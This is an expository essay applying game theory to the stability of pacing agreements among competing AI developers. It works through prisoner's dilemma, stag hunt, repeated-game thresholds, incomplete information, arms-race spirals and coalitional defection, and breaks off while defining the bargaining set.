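# Defection and the Stability of Agreements Among Competing AI Developers Under Incomplete Information

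## Agreements without an enforcer: the basic ideas

Frontier developers are the companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems. They sometimes make or propose agreements to limit their own work, for example by training new models more slowly or running certain safety tests before a release. An agreement here is a joint plan of action that the parties have accepted, whether or not any outsider can enforce it. A party defects when it departs from the plan, openly or in secret. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out when the parties would keep to such a plan rather than defect.

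The question became practical in July 2026, when employees of rival developers signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its web page listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", they wrote, but each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the frontier as a whole, meaning to deliberately limit the speed of development without stopping it. Their only request was that the US government support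 an international effort to develop those tools.

Press reports made stronger claims than the statement did. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down, although the signatories had asked only for the means to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said that no single lab could risk slowing down alone, and called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The statement itself mentions only pressure, which may be weak or strong, and gives little indication of what would happen if everyone slowed at once.

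Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). A lone slowdown may also improve safety less than a joint one. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab adopts the pace that all would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. Company leaders have since made their own pacing proposals. Whether any joint slowdown would last depends on what each party gains by keeping to it.

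### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A player is a party that makes a decision, here a developer treated as a single decision-maker. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation in which it might have to act. If each player acts only once, its strategy is the action it takes. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about, so a developer's payoff may include its safety and reputation as well as its profit.

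A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, if *s\** is the set of equilibrium strategies and *u* is a player's payoff, then for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s* open to it,

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*, *s*₋ᵢ\*),

where −*i* stands for all the other players. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. So a game can have several equilibria, and the definition alone does not predict which of them the players will reach. It also tests only one player's departure at a time, and leaves aside what a group could gain by departing together.

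An agreement is binding if an outside party, such as a court, can make the signatories keep it. Non-cooperative game theory deals with parties who cannot make binding agreements, as the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten explains. Such parties can still agree, but the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it is in that party's interest to do so. The actions it prescribes must therefore form at least a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, some party can gain by defecting even when it expects everyone else to comply.

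### Two developers agree to limit their pace

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to limit their pace. In each period, each developer keeps or breaks the agreement without first seeing what the other does. The first number in each cell is A's payoff for the period, and the second is B's.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, so breaking is A's dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. When both developers break the agreement, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by keeping it. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and when it is played for a single period, its only equilibrium is for both developers to break the agreement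 and race.

A stable outcome can still be bad for everyone involved. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find an extreme case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Above a critical market size, the firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

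The table also shows how large a penalty an enforcer would need to impose. If a regulator took more than 2 from any developer that broke the agreement, a lone defector would get less than 3, and a developer that defected alongside its rival would get less than 0. Keeping the agreement would then be the dominant strategy. Without a regulator, the loss has to come from something else, such as the other developer's response in later periods.

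### The same choice with other numbers

The game changes if a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a developer that races ahead exposes itself to much of the danger it creates. A developer now does better by keeping the agreement if its rival keeps it (3 rather than 2), but still does better by breaking it if its rival breaks it (1 rather than 0). This game is called a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In one equilibrium both developers keep the agreement, and in another both break it. Both developers prefer the first.

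Exchanging the 3 and the 1 in the first table produces what game theorists call deadlock, in which both developers are better off racing than slowing together. Breaking the agreement is again dominant, but neither developer regrets the result.

| A developer's payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| it breaks, the other keeps | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| both keep | 3 | 3 | 1 |
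| both break | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| it keeps, the other breaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each game calls for a different remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will cooperate has even more reason to defect: doing so guarantees it the payoff of 5. Either someone else has to change the payoffs, or the developers have to penalize defection themselves. In a stag hunt, a developer that is sure the other will cooperate will keep the agreement without being made to, so the remedy is to give each developer that assurance. In deadlock, the developers do not want any joint slowdown. Only a change in what they expect from the race, such as a higher estimate of its danger, could make them want one.

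Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. They name five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four numbers in the tables: a higher payoff when both parties keep the agreement, a smaller loss for a party that keeps it while the other breaks it, a smaller gain for a party that breaks it while the other keeps it, and a worse result when both break it.

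### Which game are developers in?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives *A* and the second receives *B*. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates has only a chance *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses it *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c*, and a stag-hunt coordination game if *c* exceeds the gain.

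With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2. A shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma, where accelerating alone yields 7 and joint restraint yields 6. If the shared cost is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5, and the game is a stag hunt. Deadlock cannot arise in this model, because joint acceleration leaves the chances even and only adds the cost. A developer that values early arrival for its own sake would reject that assumption.

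The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a similar division based on the probability of catastrophe. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if the system is safe and loses *D* if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. Building alone beats joint restraint only if (1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, which means *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once *p* passes 10 percent. If they think it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. One reader objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

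Only the RAND formula includes a prize for second place. In the essay, joint restraint means that nobody builds the system, so nobody comes second, while in the RAND model somebody reaches AGI at either pace. A pacing agreement is closer to the RAND case because first prize can still be won, which makes the temptation to defect harder to remove than under a complete ban.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, test the case for racing between nations by changing the payoffs one at a time. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a nation gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. They first lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risk, which leaves the dilemma in place. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the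 loser, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But with a tie at 3, a nation that sees even a small chance that its rival will race still does better by racing, because 1 is more than 0. Restraint is strictly the best response to restraint only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. They also argue that a nation's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, an effect that a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

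None of this establishes which game AI companies are in. The July statement is some evidence against deadlock, since people who preferred the race would have little reason to ask for tools to slow it. But employees signed it, and their companies may weigh things differently. The statement is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in either game a developer would welcome a joint slowdown and feel pressure not to slow down alone.

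In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity when they used a language model to match entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The 604 entries that involved several strategic actors fitted about three games each on average. Competing developers may not even have the same incentives as each other. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, whose players are states, under some conditions the leader would rather pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

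Limiting each company to two actions is also a simplification. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate to different degrees, and that a vague agreement may leave it unclear what counts as breaking it.

### Not knowing a rival, and not seeing it

The tables so far assume that each developer knows the other's payoffs. Incomplete information means that some party does not know another's payoffs, abilities or beliefs. For example, developer A may not know whether B values a lone sprint at 5 or only 2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this as ignorance about the game itself, and explains how Harsanyi made it tractable in 1967. Each player has a type, which represents all its private information relevant to the game, such as how strong its unreleased model is or how much risk it will accept. The other players do not observe this type, but they assign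 a probability to each type it could be.

In such a game, a strategy specifies an action for each type a player might be. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type's action gives it the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

Suppose that each developer is either cautious, with the stag-hunt payoffs, or eager, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each knows its own type and believes that the other is cautious with probability *q*. An eager developer always breaks the agreement. A cautious developer that expects other cautious developers to keep it can compare two sums:

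- keeping yields 3*q*, because it gets 3 from a cautious rival and 0 from an eager one;
- breaking yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*.

Keeping the agreement is better only if *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.6, keeping yields 1.8 and breaking yields 1.6, so two cautious developers keep the agreement. At *q* = 0.4, keeping yields 1.2 and breaking yields 1.4, so they break it, although each would have kept it if it had known the other's type. Universal breaking is an equilibrium at every value of *q*, as it is in the plain stag hunt. Real developers also have no agreed *q* to start from. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) drops the usual assumption that players share the same prior beliefs, because they may enter a game with different information and judgements.

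Imperfect monitoring is a different problem, in which the parties cannot observe each other's actions exactly or immediately. A may know that B values a lone sprint at 5 but not whether B is sprinting. Fudenberg and Koh give the example that matters most for AI, which is that a company may be running more capable models internally than the ones it has released. If B breaches the agreement by training a stronger model and releases it months later, A learns of the breach only on release, after B has had those months to build a lead.

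Different evidence helps with each problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such public support may raise a rival's estimate of *q*. Rivals would need some view of what a company is training to find out whether it is keeping to an agreed pace.

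## Two reasons to defect: the gain from it and the fear of being second

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, breaking the agreement was each developer's dominant strategy because the game lasted a single period. Real developers train one model after another, so a developer that breaks a pacing agreement this quarter faces the same rival next quarter. The rival's likely response may deter it, depending on the size of the immediate gain, the size of the later loss and how much the developer values the future. A developer that does not care about the gain may still break the agreement if it fears that its rival will do so first. To last, an agreement must meet a separate condition for each motive, and the condition for fear is stricter.

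### When later losses outweigh a gain today

Suppose the two developers play the same game repeatedly, with no fixed end. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's, so a payoff two periods away has weight δ². Suppose also that both developers follow a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger, under which each keeps the agreement until someone breaks it, then breaks it in every later period.

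A developer that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every period after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) turns them into averages per period, and keeping is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from one period of defection. The denominator is that gain plus 2, the defector's loss in each later period.

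Economists developed conditions of this kind to study price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold of 0.5 for two firms that share a monopoly profit. A firm that undercuts its partner doubles its profit for one period, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. The same algebra applies to a safety agreement, although a safety regulator would want the agreement to last, unlike a competition authority dealing with a cartel.

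Ivaldi and colleagues add that retaliation deters only if the other developers would want to carry it out after a defection. The grim trigger meets this requirement, because once one developer races, racing is the other's best reply. The punishment need not last forever. If the developers race for *n* periods after a defection and then return to the agreement, the defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of those periods, so the agreement holds if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1. One period is never enough, two are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54.

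All this assumes that the other developer notices at once. If a defection goes unseen for *k* periods, the defector collects 5 in each of them before its payoff drops to 1. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good only if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

δ must be at least 0.79 when *k* = 3 and at least 0.94 when *k* = 12. In other words, the delay must be shorter than the time over which the developer discounts future payoffs by half.

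Even for a patient AI developer, the future may lose half its weight quickly. An interest rate of 10 percent a year gives a yearly discount factor of 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is far above the threshold. But the developer also has to allow for the chance that the race will end, after which no rival can punish it. If it puts that chance at 40 percent a year, its yearly factor falls to 0.91 × 0.6, or 0.55, and the future loses half its weight in about fourteen months. At 75 percent a year, this takes less than six months, and the developer gains from a defection that stays hidden for longer than that.

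The condition is harder to meet when the response takes time to implement or the defector keeps part of its advantage after discovery. The value of *k* has to cover the whole time before the defector feels the response, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) counts the delay in implementing a response as well as the delay in detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races undetected builds a lasting lead. If such a lead raised the defector's later payoff from 1 to 2, the threshold without any delay would rise from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 0.67.

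The condition is hard to check. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies a trigger arrangement to AI governance but does not measure the discount factor or the chance of detection.

### What the folk theorem establishes

The 0.5 threshold is one case of a general result that game theorists call the folk theorem. In a game repeated without a known end, players who are patient enough can sustain, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that they could reach together and that give each player more than it could secure alone. They can do so using only threats that they would carry out. In the running example, either developer can secure 1 per period by always breaking the agreement, so an average of 3 each qualifies.

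Sufficiently patient developers could also sustain many other outcomes. For example, they could agree to let A sprint in one period out of four while B always holds back, which would give A an average of 3.5 and B 2.25. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, since neither developer gains by being the only one to slow down. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible among patient players but gives no reason to expect it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

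Repeated interaction among AI developers at most adds a cooperative equilibrium to the racing one, so it does not guarantee that they will cooperate. The cooperative equilibrium exists only if developers can see each other's moves well enough to punish defection and the game has no known last period.

### A last period, or a last great prize

Suppose both developers face a prisoner's dilemma and know that the race will end after period 10. Both break the agreement in period 10, because there is no later period in which to punish them. In period 9 they already know this will happen whatever they do, so defecting then brings no later punishment, and both break the agreement then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In a prisoner's dilemma, any agreement that expires on a fixed date has this weakness. The argument does not hold in a stag hunt, because keeping the agreement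 can be an equilibrium even in the last period.

An uncertain end avoids the problem because there is always some chance of another period. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared laboratory games of the same expected length and found significantly more cooperation when a random draw ended the game than when players knew the last round. But Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Lugovskyy and colleagues found no higher contributions under a random end in a similar comparison using a public good. Contributions did, however, fall more steeply between the first round and the last when the end was known.

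An agreement can also fail without a fixed end date if the gain from defecting grows as the end of the race approaches. Suppose the gain from a sprint is *m* times its usual size in the current period, while later losses are unchanged. The developer now compares a gain of 2*m* with a loss of 2δ/(1 − δ), so the agreement holds only if δ ≥ *m*/(1 + *m*). A gain three times the usual size requires a discount factor of at least 0.75, and a gain nine times the usual size requires at least 0.9. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same pattern in markets with fluctuating demand, where a price agreement is hardest to sustain at the peak because the gain from cheating is largest then, while the punishment comes later, when demand is ordinary. If both developers expect the agreement to collapse for good in a particular period, that period has the same effect as a known end date, and the agreement unravels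 beforehand.

Steady growth makes cooperation easier. If a market grows at a rate *g* each period, firms act as if their discount factor were δ(1 + *g*), because tomorrow's profits are larger than today's. Growth endangers cooperation when it leads up to one decisive moment. Ivaldi and colleagues similarly argue that a drastic innovation may give one firm such an advantage that future cooperation is worth less to it and its rivals can do it less harm.

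Whether AI development has a decisive moment is disputed. Askell and colleagues called the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and thought companies might compete to stay ahead indefinitely. They also warned that very rapid progress could make responsible development "more like a one-shot game than an iterated game", even without a single decisive discovery. A developer that expects automated AI research to soon speed up progress has reason to discount next year's payoffs heavily, even if it is patient about money.

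### The fear of being second

The 0.5 threshold rests on the generous assumption that a developer deciding whether to keep the agreement is certain its rival will keep it. In practice, the developer may suspect that its rival has already decided to race.

Suppose A believes that B will follow the grim trigger with probability *p* and will otherwise break the agreement in every period. If A follows the grim trigger too, it averages 3 against a cooperative rival. Against a racing rival it gets 0 in the first period and 1 from then on, for an average of δ. If A always breaks the agreement, it averages 5 − 4δ against the cooperative rival and 1 against the racing one. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

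3*p* + δ(1 − *p*) ≥ (5 − 4δ)*p* + (1 − *p*).

At even odds, *p* = 0.5, this becomes 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3 + 1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6.

The new terms in the numerator, 1 − 0, are what a developer loses in the period when it keeps the agreement and its rival breaks it. The earlier threshold left them out because a developer that trusts its rival completely expects no such loss.

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either of two strategies. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, keeping the agreement is an equilibrium but is not risk-dominant. At δ = 0.55, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or break the agreement averages 1.78 by keeping it and 1.9 by breaking it. The developer would keep the agreement if it were sure its rival would too, but breaks it out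 of caution.

Solving the inequality for *p* gives the least trust a developer needs, (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Discount factor | Least probability that the rival is cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 6% |

A patient developer needs less trust in its rival to cooperate, because it loses little by being exploited for one period and gains a great deal if the rival turns out to be cooperative. Slow detection weakens this effect. If a developer needs *k* periods to notice that its rival is racing, δᵏ replaces δ here too, and with *k* = 3 the threshold for δ at even odds rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

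Even odds are a convention, and a developer may have good reason to think its rival more or less likely than that to cooperate. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) instead derived the stricter threshold from axioms about which equilibrium players should select, and found in an experiment that it had strong predictive power.

### What people do in repeated dilemmas

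The best evidence on both thresholds comes from Dal Bó and Fréchette, who pooled the raw data of 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factor. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, and the probability of continuing served as the discount factor. Players could see every move their partner made, and each played at least seven games. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

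| | Game 1 | Game 7 | Game 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

As players gained experience, their cooperation depended more on the chance of another round. In the survey's estimates, raising that chance from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. These estimates are for a slightly milder dilemma than the running example, with 4 in place of 5.

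When the discount factor fell between the two thresholds, so that cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a one-shot dilemma. Even when cooperation was risk-dominant, its rate was low in some treatments, including one where the discount factor was 0.875 but a lone cooperator stood to lose heavily. Rates were high only when cooperation was worthwhile even for a player with little confidence that the other would cooperate. Applied to the running example, the estimates for the fifteenth game imply first-round cooperation of about 43 percent at δ = 0.5, 51 percent at 0.6 and 75 percent at 0.9.

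Trust also depended on how earlier partners had played. A player whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, which was usually with a new partner.

The survey drew 73 percent of its participants from experiments that one or both of its authors had co-written, but the main results hold in other researchers' data too. It is less certain that they apply to companies. The participants knew the payoffs, knew the chance of another round and saw every defection immediately. AI developers have to guess at all three, so fear probably influences their decisions more than it did the participants'. Fear doesn't explain all the variation, though. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated dilemmas against robots, and some still made errors while others showed a persistent bias towards cooperation.

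*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a setting closer to AI development. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that a higher maximum would make participants choose more safely and that attitudes to risk would explain who took chances.

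In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later decisions by 338 participants, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had made one in the previous round, according to the fullest model. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, though the estimate for race position was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. These results fit the idea that people race because they are afraid of losing ground. But a player who responds to an unsafe choice with another may equally be punishing the rival, as a trigger strategy requires, and the experiment cannot easily separate the two motives.

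### How a small doubt spreads

Risk dominance takes a party's doubt as given. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, explain how a tiny doubt can grow until no party cooperates, even though almost all of them would prefer to. In their model, two states each decide, once and simultaneously, whether to build new weapons. If neither arms, both get 0. A state that arms loses *c*, but also gains μ if the other does not arm. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*, which is greater than any state's *c*. For AI developers, arming corresponds to breaking a pacing agreement, *c* to the expense and danger of a sprint, and *d* to the harm of being left behind.

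The argument runs as follows.

1. Each state knows its own cost but not the other's. It knows only how likely each cost is, and its own cost tells it nothing about the other's.
2. A few types, those with a cost below μ, gain by arming whatever the other state does. Neither state can be sure that it is not facing one of them.
3. Arming protects a state against being caught unarmed. A state that puts probability *p* on the other's arming does better to arm if its cost is below (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.
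4. Because some types always arm, *p* is above zero, and types with a cost just above μ arm as a precaution. Each state can work this out about the other, so *p* is higher than it first seemed, and types with slightly higher costs arm as well.
5. There are always enough types at the low end to keep this going. In symbols, *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of types whose cost is at most *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition.

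It follows that every type arms, and that no other equilibrium exists.

Doubt can lead every type to arm even when few would arm regardless. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with *d* = 12 and μ = 0.1. Only 1 percent of types would arm regardless. Knowing this, all types with a cost below 0.22 arm, which is 2.2 percent of them. The next two rounds of reasoning raise the share to 3.6 percent and then 5.3 percent. It reaches 30 percent after ten rounds and 100 percent after seventeen.

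The two-type example in the previous section gave a much more hopeful answer. A cautious developer kept the agreement as long as it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to be cautious too, so a 1 percent chance of an eager rival would not have made it defect. The answer changes when developers may have any degree of reluctance to race, because each then has to worry about a rival slightly less reluctant than itself.

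The conclusion depends on the premises, and the fifth fails if types with low costs are rare enough. Suppose that in the same example the share of types with a cost below *c* is (*c*/10)² instead of *c*/10. Restraint is then an equilibrium for all but about one type in ten thousand, because arming stops spreading almost as soon as it starts. The first premise requires real uncertainty on both sides. If both states' costs lie close to a known value, or if one state's cost is public knowledge, restraint can usually survive. The fourth requires players to reason many steps ahead. In the example with evenly spread costs, a company that thought only three steps ahead would expect just 5 percent of types to arm.

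### What talk can repair

Economists call treaties without an enforcer cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody. Such treaties might seem useless here because every type of state wants the other to stay unarmed, and so has a reason to send whatever message sounds most reassuring. If every state simply announced its type, aggressive states would do better to lie, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would still be certain.

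They nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk works. Each state says either "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding whether to arm. The types with the lowest costs of arming, including those that always arm, say "Dove" to catch the other state unarmed. The types with the highest costs also say "Dove", and a narrow group in between says "Hawk". If both states say "Hawk", neither arms. If their messages differ, both arm. If both say "Dove", the low-cost types arm and the high-cost types do not.

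The intermediate types are willing to sound aggressive because they care most about matching the other state's choice. By saying "Hawk" they always learn what the other will do, although they end up in more arms races. Their honesty helps everyone else. A state that hears "Dove" knows that it is not dealing with an intermediate type, and without those types the chain of precaution breaks. The sincere types can then trust a state that says "Dove", provided that insincere ones are rare.

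With evenly spread costs and the other numbers above, about 15 percent of types are insincere doves, 5 percent are hawks and 80 percent are sincere doves. The chance that neither state arms rises from zero to about 63 percent. If μ were 0.01, so that only one type in a thousand always armed, the chance would be about 85 percent. It approaches 100 percent as such types disappear.

Even with talk, an insincere dove arms against a sincere one about 24 percent of the time in the first of those cases. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that sometimes prevents a race must allow this kind of deception, because a state that always arms will never admit it. They cite Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain as an insincere dovish move and suggest that the 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides. Other equilibria exist, including one in which the states ignore what they hear and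 race.

All of this applies only if most parties are in a stag hunt, because reassurance does not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated dilemma, talk may still help the players settle on the cooperative equilibrium. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose. The cooperation he observed in laboratory experiments matched this factor's predictions where they differed from those of the two thresholds above.

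### Which terms developers could change

Askell and colleagues applied much of this reasoning to AI companies in 2019. Their condition for cooperation is the single-period version of the trust inequality, and each of the five factors they name improves one of its terms. The table shows how a half-point improvement would change the running example's two thresholds, which start at 0.5 and 0.6.

| Factor | Term it changes | Threshold for gain | Threshold for fear |
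|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *p*, the chance that the rival cooperates | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Shared Upside | both keep: 3 becomes 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Low Exposure | keeping alone: 0 becomes 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Low Advantage | breaking alone: 5 becomes 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Shared Downside | both break: 1 becomes 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

High Trust doesn't change either threshold, because the first is calculated for full trust and the second for even odds. It matters between the thresholds, where a developer that is 70 percent sure its rival will comply keeps an agreement that it would break at 50 percent. Low Exposure reduces only the fear of being second. A company that knows it can recover quickly from a rival's sprint has less reason to sprint first, but it would gain just as much from doing so.

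The other three factors weaken both motives. Askell and colleagues point out that legal liability and safety regulation lower the payoff from underinvesting in safety, whether a company does it alone or along with everyone else. Close competition raises that payoff, because a small sprint is then enough to take the lead. Low Advantage is also the main concern of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which compares possible AI agreements between two states or blocs. It treats an agreement as most stable when defecting first adds the least to a party's chance of winning the race.

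In practice the factors affect each other. If one company thinks AI is less dangerous than its rivals do, it sees less risk in racing. As Askell and colleagues note, the more cautious companies then have more reason to expect that nobody will match their restraint, and when one side visibly loses trust, the other tends to lose it too. This is an informal version of the spiral that Baliga and Sjöström describe.

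The 2019 analysis deliberately concentrates on pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. It also acknowledges that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that were true of frontier AI, the payoff for breaking the agreement alone might fall from 5 to 3, and no developer would gain by defecting against a rival it trusted. Fear of being second could still lead a developer to defect. If it thought its rival was equally likely to keep or break the agreement, it would need a discount factor of at least one third to keep the agreement itself.

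## When a group defects together, and how others answer

The thresholds in the previous section apply to a developer that defects alone. In an agreement with three or more parties, two may leave together, and a plan that deters each one separately may not deter the pair. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) studied players who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. They concluded that a Nash equilibrium is not always self-enforcing, because a group of players can often deviate together in a way that benefits all of them.

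The other parties may respond with a counter-deviation, a further departure from the agreement that can cancel the group's gain. Game theorists disagree about which responses should deter a group from defecting, and their definitions of stability lead to different predictions for the same agreement.

### Three developers with 6 to share

Suppose developers A, B and C earn 6 in total by keeping a pacing agreement. Any two could instead earn 6 between them by pooling their research and computing power and leaving the third behind. A developer on its own earns 0. Each group can divide its earnings however it likes, and the three have agreed to take 2 each.

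No developer gains by leaving alone, since it would get 0. But A and B can leave together and take 3 each. A coalition is any group of parties that can act together, and it blocks an outcome if it can get every member a better result by acting on its own. Every pair can block the equal split this way. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can block.

In this game the core is empty. If A, B and C receive *a*, *b* and *c*, no pair can block the division only if

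*a* + *b* ≥ 6, *a* + *c* ≥ 6 and *b* + *c* ≥ 6.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 18, so the total would have to be at least 9. Only 6 is available, so no division satisfies all three. For example, if A and B take 3 each, C can offer B 3.5 and keep 2.5. A can then offer C 3 and keep 3, and the bidding can go on forever. If the full agreement were worth 9, an equal split would give each developer 3 and no pair could improve on it. A pact of three is safe from defecting pairs here only if it earns at least 1.5 times as much as a pact of two.

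The core is usually criticized as too strict. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, points out that members of a blocking coalition are assumed to leave without regard for the players outside it, who may have a reason to stop the coalition from forming. In the example, C loses everything if A and B leave, and it has something to offer either of them.

### Bidding the defector's partner away

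Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's bargaining set, from 1964, gives the excluded party one reply. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) sets out the definitions:

- An objection by one player against another names a coalition that includes the first player but not the second. It also names a division, within the coalition's means, that gives every member more than the agreement does.
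- A counter-objection by the second player names a coalition that includes that player but not the objector. Anyone who belongs to both coalitions must get at least what the objector offered, and the other members must get at least what the agreement gives them.
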